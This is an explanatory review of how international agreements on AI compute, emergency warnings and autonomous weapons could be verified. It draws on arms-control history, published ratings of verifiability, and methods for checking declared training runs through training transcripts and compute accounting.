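# Verifying international commitments on AI compute, emergencies and autonomous weapons

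## What it means to verify a commitment about AI

Verification is any process by which one party to an international agreement assesses whether another is complying. The idea comes from arms control, where states have argued for a century about how closely they may look at each other's arsenals, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). States could promise each other to limit the training of powerful AI systems, to give warning of AI accidents, or to keep weapons under human control. A state that keeps such a promise while its rival breaks it may end up worse off than with no agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, gives this as the main reason why AI agreements may need verification.

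Suppose states A and B each promise to keep no more than 500 tanks. When A checks B's tanks, A is the verifier and B, which has to show that it is complying, is the prover. The roles reverse when B checks A. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses these terms and distinguishes two kinds of verification. In unilateral verification, A works without B's help, for example by photographing B's bases from orbit, intercepting its radio traffic or paying its officers for information. In cooperative verification, B helps by giving A a list of its depots, opening its sheds to inspectors or letting A install a camera at the gate. The two support each other, since A can use its satellite photographs to check whether B's list is accurate.

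Such an arrangement is technically verifiable if A would find B's 501st tank reliably and early enough to matter. It is politically verifiable if B would let A's inspectors into the sheds. A scheme can meet either condition without meeting the other.

States also demand more verification when a violation could harm them more. According to Harack and colleagues, states refused to agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the verification problem, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) puts the question of whether adversaries will negotiate at all ahead of the technical ones. Some commitments cannot be verified, such as a promise only to have good intentions,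 because the verifier has nothing to observe.

### When checking deters, and when a warning comes in time

Inspectors do not have to catch every cheat. Cheating stops paying once

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose B would gain 10 units of advantage from a secret stock of tanks, but would lose 40 units if A found out, through sanctions or because A built more tanks in reply. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, B is indifferent. At 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 12, so B does better not to cheat. If the penalty falls to 20, A needs a detection chance above 50 per cent to deter B. If the penalty falls below 10, even certain detection would not deter B, so verification is of little use without some means of enforcement.

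The penalty also has to be one that A can impose. As Harack and colleagues note, publishing evidence from spies may reveal how a state got it, so A may know about the breach and keep quiet.

The other condition is about time:

time to detect a breach < time to exploit it.

Suppose B needs 12 weeks to turn diverted nuclear material into a bomb. Inspectors who visit every four weeks and wait two more for laboratory results will raise the alarm within six weeks if they spot the diversion on their first visit after it. That leaves at least six weeks to respond. Inspectors who visit only twice a year may arrive after the bomb is finished, even if they never miss a diversion.

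The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, builds both conditions into its work. Its inspections aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. According to an IAEA account of these rules, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms in uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. According to the same account, the rules forbid diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors never have to prove what the missing material was for.

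Deterrence is harder to quantify in practice than in the multiplication above. In its glossary, the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects only that it rises with the agency's ability to detect violations.

### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

States rarely agree to extensive checking, even though it could deter cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also make the state that reveals it less secure. For example, an inspector who enters a shed to count tanks also learns how many of them run, where the fuel is and how thick the walls are.

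Their argument takes the form of a bargaining model between a state that may arm, here B, and a state that may monitor it, here A. Leaving out the discount that both sides apply to future payoffs, B keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what the new arms would be worth to B, compared with being caught and punished, and k is what the effort costs. S is the total that the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most A can offer B for complying and take away for cheating. B loses that reward if A detects the effort, and also if it succeeds, because in the model successful arming becomes obvious at once.

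The minimum detection chance A needs rises steeply with the speed at which B can arm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S = 4, G = 10 and k = 0.4. If λ is 0.2, A needs a detection chance of at least 25 per cent. If B can arm faster, so that λ is 0.3, the minimum doubles to 50 per cent.

This sets a minimum level of openness. If openness had no other effect, B could allow more access until A was satisfied, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always exist, even without perfect monitoring. But openness also improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race. Past some level, A would gain more by exploiting what its inspectors have learned than by keeping the deal. B foresees this and will not allow that much access, so there is also a maximum. If A needs a 50 per cent chance of detection, for example, but any access that gives more than 40 per cent would expose B to attack, no deal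 is possible.

Their historical cases fit this pattern fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, so only intrusive inspection could have verified a limit on aircraft. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how low its stocks had sunk, a "bareness of the cupboard" that worried the First Lord of the Admiralty.

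Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The presidential palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but Saddam Hussein also lived in them, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

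The cabinet papers and captured tapes that Coe and Vaynman cite leave little doubt that governments worried about exposure, but it is harder to establish that this worry was the main obstacle. The arms races they study make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures how large the rivalries were, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the domestic quarrels are so bitter because the trade-off is severe, with hawks demanding inspections that the other side cannot safely accept.

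The trade-off can be eased, however. A neutral inspectorate can help if both sides trust it, though the inspections in Iraq gave suspicious governments reason not to. Narrower tools can help more. For example, the superpowers agreed on a factory sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) suggests judging any new tool of this kind by how it affects concealment and unilateral monitoring, and by whether a state can show that it controls what the tool reveals.

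### Proving that something is absent

One photograph is enough to show that a country has a tank, but showing that it has no hidden tank means ruling out every place where one could be. Suppose the country has hidden a tank in one of its 100 barns. Inspectors who search 90 barns at random still have a one in ten chance of missing it, and that assumes they know there are only 100 barns.

IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on the sites that states declared. After undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states, the agency began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete (leaving nothing out) as well as correct (describing every listed item truthfully). For a state that accepts the wider checks, the agency can now draw what it calls a broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. According to the IAEA glossary,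 this conclusion is based on finding "no indications" of diversion or of undeclared activity. It is a judgement made after a thorough search, which is weaker than proof, but states apparently accept it.

Coe and Vaynman argue, contrary to some scholars, that inspections could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons. They say that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that an American-led survey team did establish the truth after the invasion at modest cost. But that team worked after Saddam Hussein's government had fallen, so its success is very little evidence of what inspections he would have accepted, though it does show that the search was technically possible.

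Harack and colleagues describe three practices that make verification manageable. Verifiers start from declarations, because a finite list gives them concrete claims to check. They look separately for anything the declarations omit. When an activity depends on a scarce input, they also count that input. If 100,000 specialised chips have entered a country and inspectors can account for the use of 97,000, a hidden project has at most 3,000 to work with. The 100,000 figure would be wrong if there were a secret factory or an unrecorded shipment.

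### What there is to count in AI

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, together with code for using them. Developers produce it through training, which requires data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a working model) and compute (computing capacity). They may then adjust its behaviour in a shorter round of training called fine-tuning. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

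Large-scale training and inference both run mostly on AI chips, which are processors specialised for this work. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and networking to run them together. A training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. If 10,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations a second for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twice as many chips would reach that total in 45 days. A compute threshold is a FLOP total above which some rule applies. Checking whether an individual training run exceeds it is a separate problem.

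Software is poorly suited to arms control. Anyone with access can copy a model file, the copy works as well as the original, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others remain. The owner can also alter the model after an inspection. Chips are easier to control because each one is a physical object that can be in only one place, and making advanced chips requires a supply chain that few can enter. Harack and colleagues point to two bottlenecks in that chain, the Dutch firm ASML, which they describe as the only supplier of the machines that print cutting-edge chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which dominates production of those chips. They also say that a programmer can write a cyber weapon on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, whereas training even a middling AI system costs at least tens of millions.

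Counting chips has a serious limit, though, because it does not show how they are used. The same chip can train a forbidden model, run a permitted one or forecast the weather, and these uses look much alike from the outside. A satellite photograph shows roughly how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same hardware each year, so a cap on chips may become less restrictive without anyone breaking it.

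### What a promise would oblige a state to do

A commitment on compute would require a state to keep its training runs below an agreed threshold, or to test large models before deploying them widely. So that a verifier could check compliance, the state would probably have to declare its chips and data centres and provide some way to confirm how it uses them. Baker and colleagues divide verification into showing that declared uses follow the rules and showing that there are no undeclared uses.

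A commitment on emergencies would oblige a state to warn another state when something goes badly wrong with an AI system, using an agreed line of communication called an incident channel. A more ambitious version would have states prepare together to detect and stop a dangerous system. There is little or nothing physical for outsiders to observe. A state would breach the commitment by staying silent, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a silent state is hiding an accident or has not had one.

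Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A commitment on these weapons would require a state to give up some of them, or to build and use them so that people keep control over the decision to attack. Harack and colleagues find that, of the cases they examine, detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons are the hardest to verify. Whether a person is in control may depend on a few lines of software inside a weapon whose workings the military has strong reasons to keep secret, and on how its operators behave in combat.

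## How the verifiability of agreements has been rated

Some researchers score the verification provisions in past arms control treaties, and others estimate how well states could verify AI agreements that nobody has signed yet. The scores for past treaties are better grounded because anyone can read the treaties. But a treaty's text only shows how much checking the parties allowed, and that checking may have detected very few violations.

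### Did more dangerous weapons get stronger checks?

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days working with it. One of the teams, Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, asked whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They gave 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 for what they call verification intensity. The score combines six variables:

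- the number of separate checking mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- how much access inspectors get (2.0)
- whether inspections start automatically or the inspected state can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors come from a third party or from the other side
- whether the treaty provides for national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors

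The team gives less weight to inspector independence and national technical means because it sees them as institutional architecture rather than direct checks on weapons. Eight of the scores show the range.

| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
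| INF Treaty (1987) | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 53.74 |
| JCPOA (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (1992) | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germs and toxins as weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

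On average, treaties on high-risk weapons have stronger checks, scoring 13.97 points more than treaties on low-risk ones. But scores vary by far more than that among treaties on weapons of mass destruction, with START I almost 40 points above the Biological Weapons Convention. Open Skies scores above the high-risk average although it doesn't limit any weapons.

Miars and colleagues attribute these exceptions more to politics than to the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted intrusive checks on the other, and each was strong enough to insist on them. When many countries negotiate, they tend to settle for weaker checks, even on equally dangerous weapons. For AI, Miars and colleagues expect states to accept reporting requirements for the most advanced models more readily than deep access to systems or training data.

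The ranking depends on weights the team chose itself, though users can adjust them in its online tool and see how the order changes. The bottom of the scale is also a little odd, since the Biological Weapons Convention scores almost 19 points despite having no verification system. The comparison is rough but useful for two days' work, and a gap of two or three points is probably not meaningful.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, another team at the event, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorted 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. By the team's count, states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

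### Missiles with inspectors, germs without

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Harack and colleagues write that specialists had worked for many years before the treaty on ways to verify nuclear arms, and that the new methods widened the range of deals politicians could realistically consider. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, testified in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's successive layers of checks were good enough.

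It is unclear how much the verification methods contributed to the INF Treaty, because by 1987 both governments also wanted a deal. The treaty shows that years of technical work can help once the politics allow a deal, but not that such work can change the politics.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance. The great powers had little fear of secret violations, partly because they could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as President Nixon reportedly said the United States would do if attacked with germs. Another obstacle was that inspectors would have to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets, because offensive and defensive research on germs look much alike. Major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001, according to Tefera and colleagues.

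AI companies have trade secrets too, so an AI treaty could run into the same objection. But states would probably find it harder to accept an AI treaty without checks. They could tolerate an unchecked ban on a weapon they considered inferior to those they already had, and few governments see AI that way. Harack and colleagues expect states to demand a good deal of certainty before they bind themselves on a technology of such high strategic value.

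New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has the second-highest of the published scores. It still expired in February 2026 without a replacement. According to Tefera and colleagues, no formal system monitors the American and Russian arsenals for the first time in decades. The INF Treaty had already collapsed in 2019. Neither ending is much evidence of how good the inspections were. New START had a fixed term, so it would have ended without renewal however well the parties could check each other.

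Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides are very vulnerable. They later say that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. These explanations don't fit together very well, because states that trust each other have less need of inspectors. Fear of cheating seems the better explanation, and it fits Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model.

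### Four conditions for a workable limit

Before anyone had rated AI agreements in a table, Lamberth and Scharre drew up a list of conditions from the history of arms control in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They separate whether states want a limit from whether states could make one work.

Whether states want to limit a weapon depends on how its military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the danger of destabilising international politics. Most states have renounced chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but nuclear disarmament remains out of reach because they are much more useful to the states that have them.

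Whether states can make a limit work depends on four conditions. First, the rule has to be clear. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without technically breaking the rule. Second, states have to be able to keep the rule. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. Third, agreements are easier when few countries have to join, as in the Cold War, when two superpowers could settle a great deal between themselves. Fourth, states have to be able to verify each other's compliance.

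Countries can verify some agreements without inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the United States and the Soviet Union used their own intelligence to check compliance with the SALT agreements of the 1970s. That makes it a stretch for Tefera and colleagues to list SALT among the achievements of an age of independent inspection. Lamberth and Scharre also count the limits on nuclear weapons on the seabed and on military bases in Antarctica as successes, though both treaties are at the bottom of the Uppsala scores. Presumably, no country had much to gain from breaking them.

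AI does badly on most of these conditions. A rule of "no AI" would be unclear, much as a nineteenth-century rule against industrialisation would have been. Many countries can build AI, so many would have to join an agreement. A weapon that runs AI can look just like one that doesn't, and its owner can update the software after inspectors leave.

Lamberth and Scharre still think narrow limits are possible if states choose rules that outsiders can check. For example, states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they run AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. States could also control advanced chips, though that would become harder if chipmaking spread.

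The four conditions are a checklist without weights, so they don't show whether a clear but poorly verified rule between two states would do better than a vague but well-verified rule among fifty.

### Five families of AI agreement

Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of possible AI agreements in a report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025. They sorted the agreements into five families by what verification would require.

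States transfer knowledge when, for example, one tells another about a newly discovered AI hazard. They transfer resources when one sends another AI chips or gives it access to a finished model. They pool resources in a joint project, such as an institution that builds AI systems to defend against dangerous ones. They prepare for emergencies by setting up ways to detect a dangerous AI system, raise the alarm and respond. They regulate AI by applying shared rules to how it is developed or used. The report leaves out promises that nobody could check even in theory and promises that need no special checking, such as a payment into a bank account.

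The findings were meant to hold up even if technology or politics changed, so Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions:

1. Developers will be able to split a training run across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so checks must cover small sites as well as large ones.
2. Algorithms may improve quickly, so the same amount of compute may produce much more capable models.
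3. Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
4. Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The assumptions about training and algorithms make breaches harder to detect, and those about secret work make checks harder to accept. A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work under easier conditions.

Here is their table in full.

| Family | Example agreement | If implemented today | After five years of serious effort |
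|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Computational emergency detection and response | No | Maybe |
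| Regulate | Regulate data-centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limitations" on transfers mean that the sending state must be willing to tolerate the risk of misuse. A country that receives chips can't easily prove that it will never resell them or divert them to its army. Better technology would help only a little, so the rating stays the same after five years.

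Agreements to pool resources rate highest because states already know how to run joint institutions, which normally give members enough information to see where the resources go. Most earlier joint institutions dealt with low-stakes matters, but the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of several West European countries under a common authority after the Second World War, involved those countries' core interests in security and prosperity.

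The rating for data centre rules improves the most, from "No" to "Yes". Harack and colleagues think that a crash programme could make a small number of key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. The plan relies on special hardware and a jointly secured facility for running checks on secret data. The rating for weapons rules improves only from "Very limited" to "Limited", because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy counter it.

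### How much the ratings can bear

The ratings are expert judgements. Harack and colleagues describe their method as a literature review and informal conversations across disciplines. They don't describe a scoring rule or a vote, and they call the ratings approximate in the captions. The report also notes that its 27 authors don't necessarily agree with every claim in it. A different group of experts could well have rated some cells differently. But the report gives long arguments for its judgements, so a critic can dispute them one by one, which is harder to do with a single number like the Uppsala score.

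A bigger problem is that each family is rated on a single example, except regulation, which has one for each of its two halves. The "Yes" for pooled resources refers to a joint project with an agreed goal. But the same family includes a far more ambitious idea, which is for states to develop the most dangerous kinds of AI only in a single shared project. That would require banning such work everywhere else, so verifying it would depend on the data-centre rules that are rated "No" today in the table.

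The ratings for transfers have a similar weakness. If a state promises to share everything it learns about AI risks, the recipient can often test whether the information is genuine, for instance by repeating an experiment. Finding out whether the sender held something back is much harder, and Harack and colleagues say it may be impossible. They mention that countries have failed to report consistently to the World Health Organization during major health emergencies.

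The recipient may also have security worries. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear arsenal, Pakistan's government feared that the technology might let the United States stop it from using its own weapons. No method available then could confirm or rule this out. The table's note on political limitations covers only the sender's worries.

The table also combines technical and political obstacles in a single rating. An agreement might be rated "Limited" because hardly any state would admit inspectors who could catch 90 per cent of breaches, or because inspectors admitted by every state would catch only 20 per cent. Better engineering would help mainly in the second case.

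Harack and colleagues say that the technology for checking data centres is broadly available and that the main remaining work is to deploy it cooperatively, which will take major political and logistical effort. Their "No" for data centres therefore means something like "not built yet". Some checks on weapons already seem technically possible, but states may refuse them because of what they would reveal. Five more years of engineering might not change that, unless it produced checks that kept the weapon's design secret.

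The "Yes" for data centres is also more confident than the text supports, and "Probably" would have been fairer. The plan needs a neutral data centre, which the parties build and secure together so that neither side can read the secret data inside. Harack and colleagues write that it is not yet fully clear whether anyone can build one, or how long it would take.

The rating for emergencies has the least support. Harack and colleagues call their discussion of the subject "underspecified", say that the field is in its infancy and warn readers not to treat their claims as definitive. Their "Maybe" also covers detection, warning and response together, although a state might accept a warning system but reject any mechanism that let other countries switch off its AI.

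The "five years of serious effort" begin when governments start working seriously on the problem, so the table doesn't predict what will be verifiable in 2030. Harack and colleagues are cautious about the technology but assume a great deal of political will, and they say that without it AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. For most of these agreements, getting governments to make the effort may be the hardest part.

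The ratings also don't specify how much certainty a state would need, which depends on the stakes, as in the earlier example of the tanks. A check that catches half of all breaches could be enough for a minor agreement but useless for one on which a country's survival depends. Harack and colleagues treat the required certainty as something for states to bargain over. That is reasonable, but it means the same agreement could deserve a "Yes" between friendly states and a "No" between rivals.

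### Other assessments of the same problem

Baker and colleagues published their working paper in the same month as the Oxford report. The policy researcher Miles Brundage is an author of both, so the paper isn't a fully independent second opinion. They found that cheats could probably get around checks built into AI chips, or attached to them, until research and development advances substantially. This agrees with the "No" for data centres today.

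They are more hopeful, however, about checks that rely on people. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. It is unclear how much, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues also think that states could set up such checks quickly, though they doubt that an agreement could rely on them alone. These views suggest that a rating of "No" is slightly too harsh for data centres today and that "very limited" might be closer.

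Researchers also disagree somewhat about how ready the technology is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), published a month before the Oxford report, concludes that most specific mechanisms are not yet technologically mature and that states would need substantial time to test and install them. Both views could be right if the parts exist but nobody has yet assembled them into a system that would withstand a determined government.

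A newer paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), ranks ways to verify an agreement missing from the Oxford table, a ban on certain kinds of AI research. It lists 28 mechanisms, groups them by target and sorts each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. For finding secret projects, whistleblowers rank first, and lie detectors and sting operations rank last. Scher, who also co-wrote the Oxford report, ranks mechanisms rather than agreements, so the list can't directly confirm or correct the earlier ratings.

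Research that needs little computing capacity poses a difficulty for the data-centre row. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 AI chips provide. A cluster that small is effectively undetectable, so researchers could secretly continue the algorithmic progress that weakens any cap on chips. Even a fully verified limit on data centres could therefore fail to achieve what states wanted from it. Scher concludes that a lasting halt to AI progress would need controls on research as well as on chips.

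In July 2026, two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory complained that the field had no structured way to judge whether proposed AI agreements are enforceable (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This gives three tasks: preventing anyone from acquiring such capacity without control, finding whatever capacity is already outside the system, and stopping controlled capacity from escaping. Separating these tasks makes it easier to see where a proposal fails. For example, a chip treaty might record every new sale and still fail because nobody can find the chips sold before it came into force.

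Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that enforcement may become harder over time, because more people will be able to break an agreement if dangerous capabilities come to require less compute. In the Oxford table, by contrast, every rating either improves or stays the same. Harack and colleagues did assume that algorithms might improve quickly, but a table with two columns can't show how delay would affect enforcement. Governments would probably have many more potential violators to watch if they began their five years of serious effort in 2030 rather than 2025.

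## A limit on large training runs

In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China on very large training runs. Each state would have to declare in advance any run that needed more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, and let monitors follow it. Undeclared runs above that threshold would be illegal.

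National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint technical office would compare those records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access if it found discrepancies. The two governments would also decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

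The agreement limits secrecy more than size, because either state could train as large a model as it liked after warning the other. Daley assumes that both states want to avoid surprises, and acknowledges not having established this. The assumption is plausible if neither state expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if a sudden scramble to catch up would harm them more than secrecy would help them. If a lead in AI could be decisive, the leading state would give up some of its advantage by warning its rival, so it would have little reason to join.

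He concludes that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over. Its rival is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access, while domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Better analysis software can make this worse, because it also extracts more secrets from the same records. For example, a series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a log of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is.

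This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off playing out over time. It is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number. The dispute helped prevent a complete ban, but the two sides still signed a useful treaty later that year by leaving out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

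### How large is a large run?

The size of a run depends on the speed its chips sustain, which is well below their top speed. For 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that run at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 40 per cent figure matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the operator claimed 30 per cent instead, the estimate for the same run would fall to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below a threshold of 10²⁵. A verifier who has only counted the chips and the days can't tell which figure is right.

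Some governments already use training-compute thresholds in domestic law. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a Californian law, SB 53, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An international threshold needs stronger checks, because states usually can't be taken to court for lying to each other, as companies can for lying to their regulators.

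### Checking a declared run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the basic method, which relies on training being repetitive. At each step, the computers take a batch of data and slightly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model file. Anyone who repeats a step with the same starting weights, batch and settings will get almost the same result. A verifier can therefore check any stretch of a run without repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original.

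1. The developer writes a training plan, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model will see it, and a seed (a short number from which a known formula generates the starting weights). It then computes a hash of the plan, a short string that would come out differently if anyone changed the plan, and gives the verifier only the hash. This is a cryptographic commitment.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint, and the developer commits to the checkpoints too. The plan, the data and the checkpoints together form the training transcript.
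3. The verifier picks some segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next. It does this only after the developer has committed, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could do honest work on those segments alone.
4. The developer brings the files for the chosen segments to a neutral data centre, which Shavit calls a trusted cluster. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes and then redo the training from the first checkpoint to the second.
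5. A segment passes if the new weights are close enough to the ones the developer saved. They never match exactly, because tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic build up over many steps.

Without the seed, a developer could easily cheat by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped and each below the threshold. If every run has to start from freshly generated weights, the verifier will notice when one doesn't. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, though, so an agreement needs a separate rule for it.

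All this shows that the declared run took place as described, but not that the developer's other chips were idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting as a remedy. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, and the verifier checks the register and calculates how much chip time is left over. The 10,000 chips above provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 could perform at most about 7 × 10²³ operations at full speed. That is far too little for a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but enough for a lot of fine-tuning.

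Shavit proposes that chips store hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, so that inspectors could take a sample of chips and match each one to a declared run. If there were 10 million chips worldwide, a verifier would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

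The comparison depends on chips with secure logging, which many of those already sold do not have. The 90 per cent also refers to catching the run within 30 days after it ends, by which time the developer could have copied the model. Daley says a system that finds a banned run only then "provides information, not a warning". Shavit's inspectors could catch a run halfway through by looking for smaller totals of computation, but they would have to inspect more chips.

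### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the developer has faked a share f of the segments, and the verifier re-runs n of them at random. One random segment is honest with probability 1 − f, and all n are honest with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If a re-run always exposes a fake, the chance of catching the developer is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the segments are faked and inspectors re-run 300 at random, the chance that they include at least one faked segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. With 100 re-runs, the chance is about 63 per cent.

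The formula does not include the length of the run, so a longer run does not require the verifier to check more segments. If the example run has 10,000 segments, 300 of them amount to 3 per cent of the work, and a neutral data centre with 1,000 similar chips could redo them in nine days. If the run were divided into 100,000 shorter segments, redoing 300 would take less than a day. But the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints, and Shavit estimates that each one may take up terabytes.

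Random sampling is much worse at finding false segments when they are rare. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 re-runs will find it about 3 per cent of the time. That could be a serious weakness, because a developer may not need many false segments to hide computation. Baker and colleagues warn that developers could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one, which might leave only a few false joins. To catch this, they suggest applying tests that need little computation to every segment, as well as re-running a few segments in full.

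### Can a developer fake the transcript?

Shavit adapted proof-of-learning, an earlier technique meant to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) had already presented ways to forge such proofs with a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed, and concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

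Shavit knew about this kind of forgery and left the problem open. His version is harder to solve in one respect, because a cheating state can work from the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. But the developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will use, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

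Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then added a test that needs little computation. A model does unusually well on data for a short while after training on it, so a verifier can test a checkpoint to judge whether the developer used the declared data just before it. Together with a commitment to the random seed, their tests caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning, but they may not catch new ones. Baker and colleagues add that compute accounting makes forgery harder, because a developer whose chip-hours are all accounted for has none left to produce a forgery.

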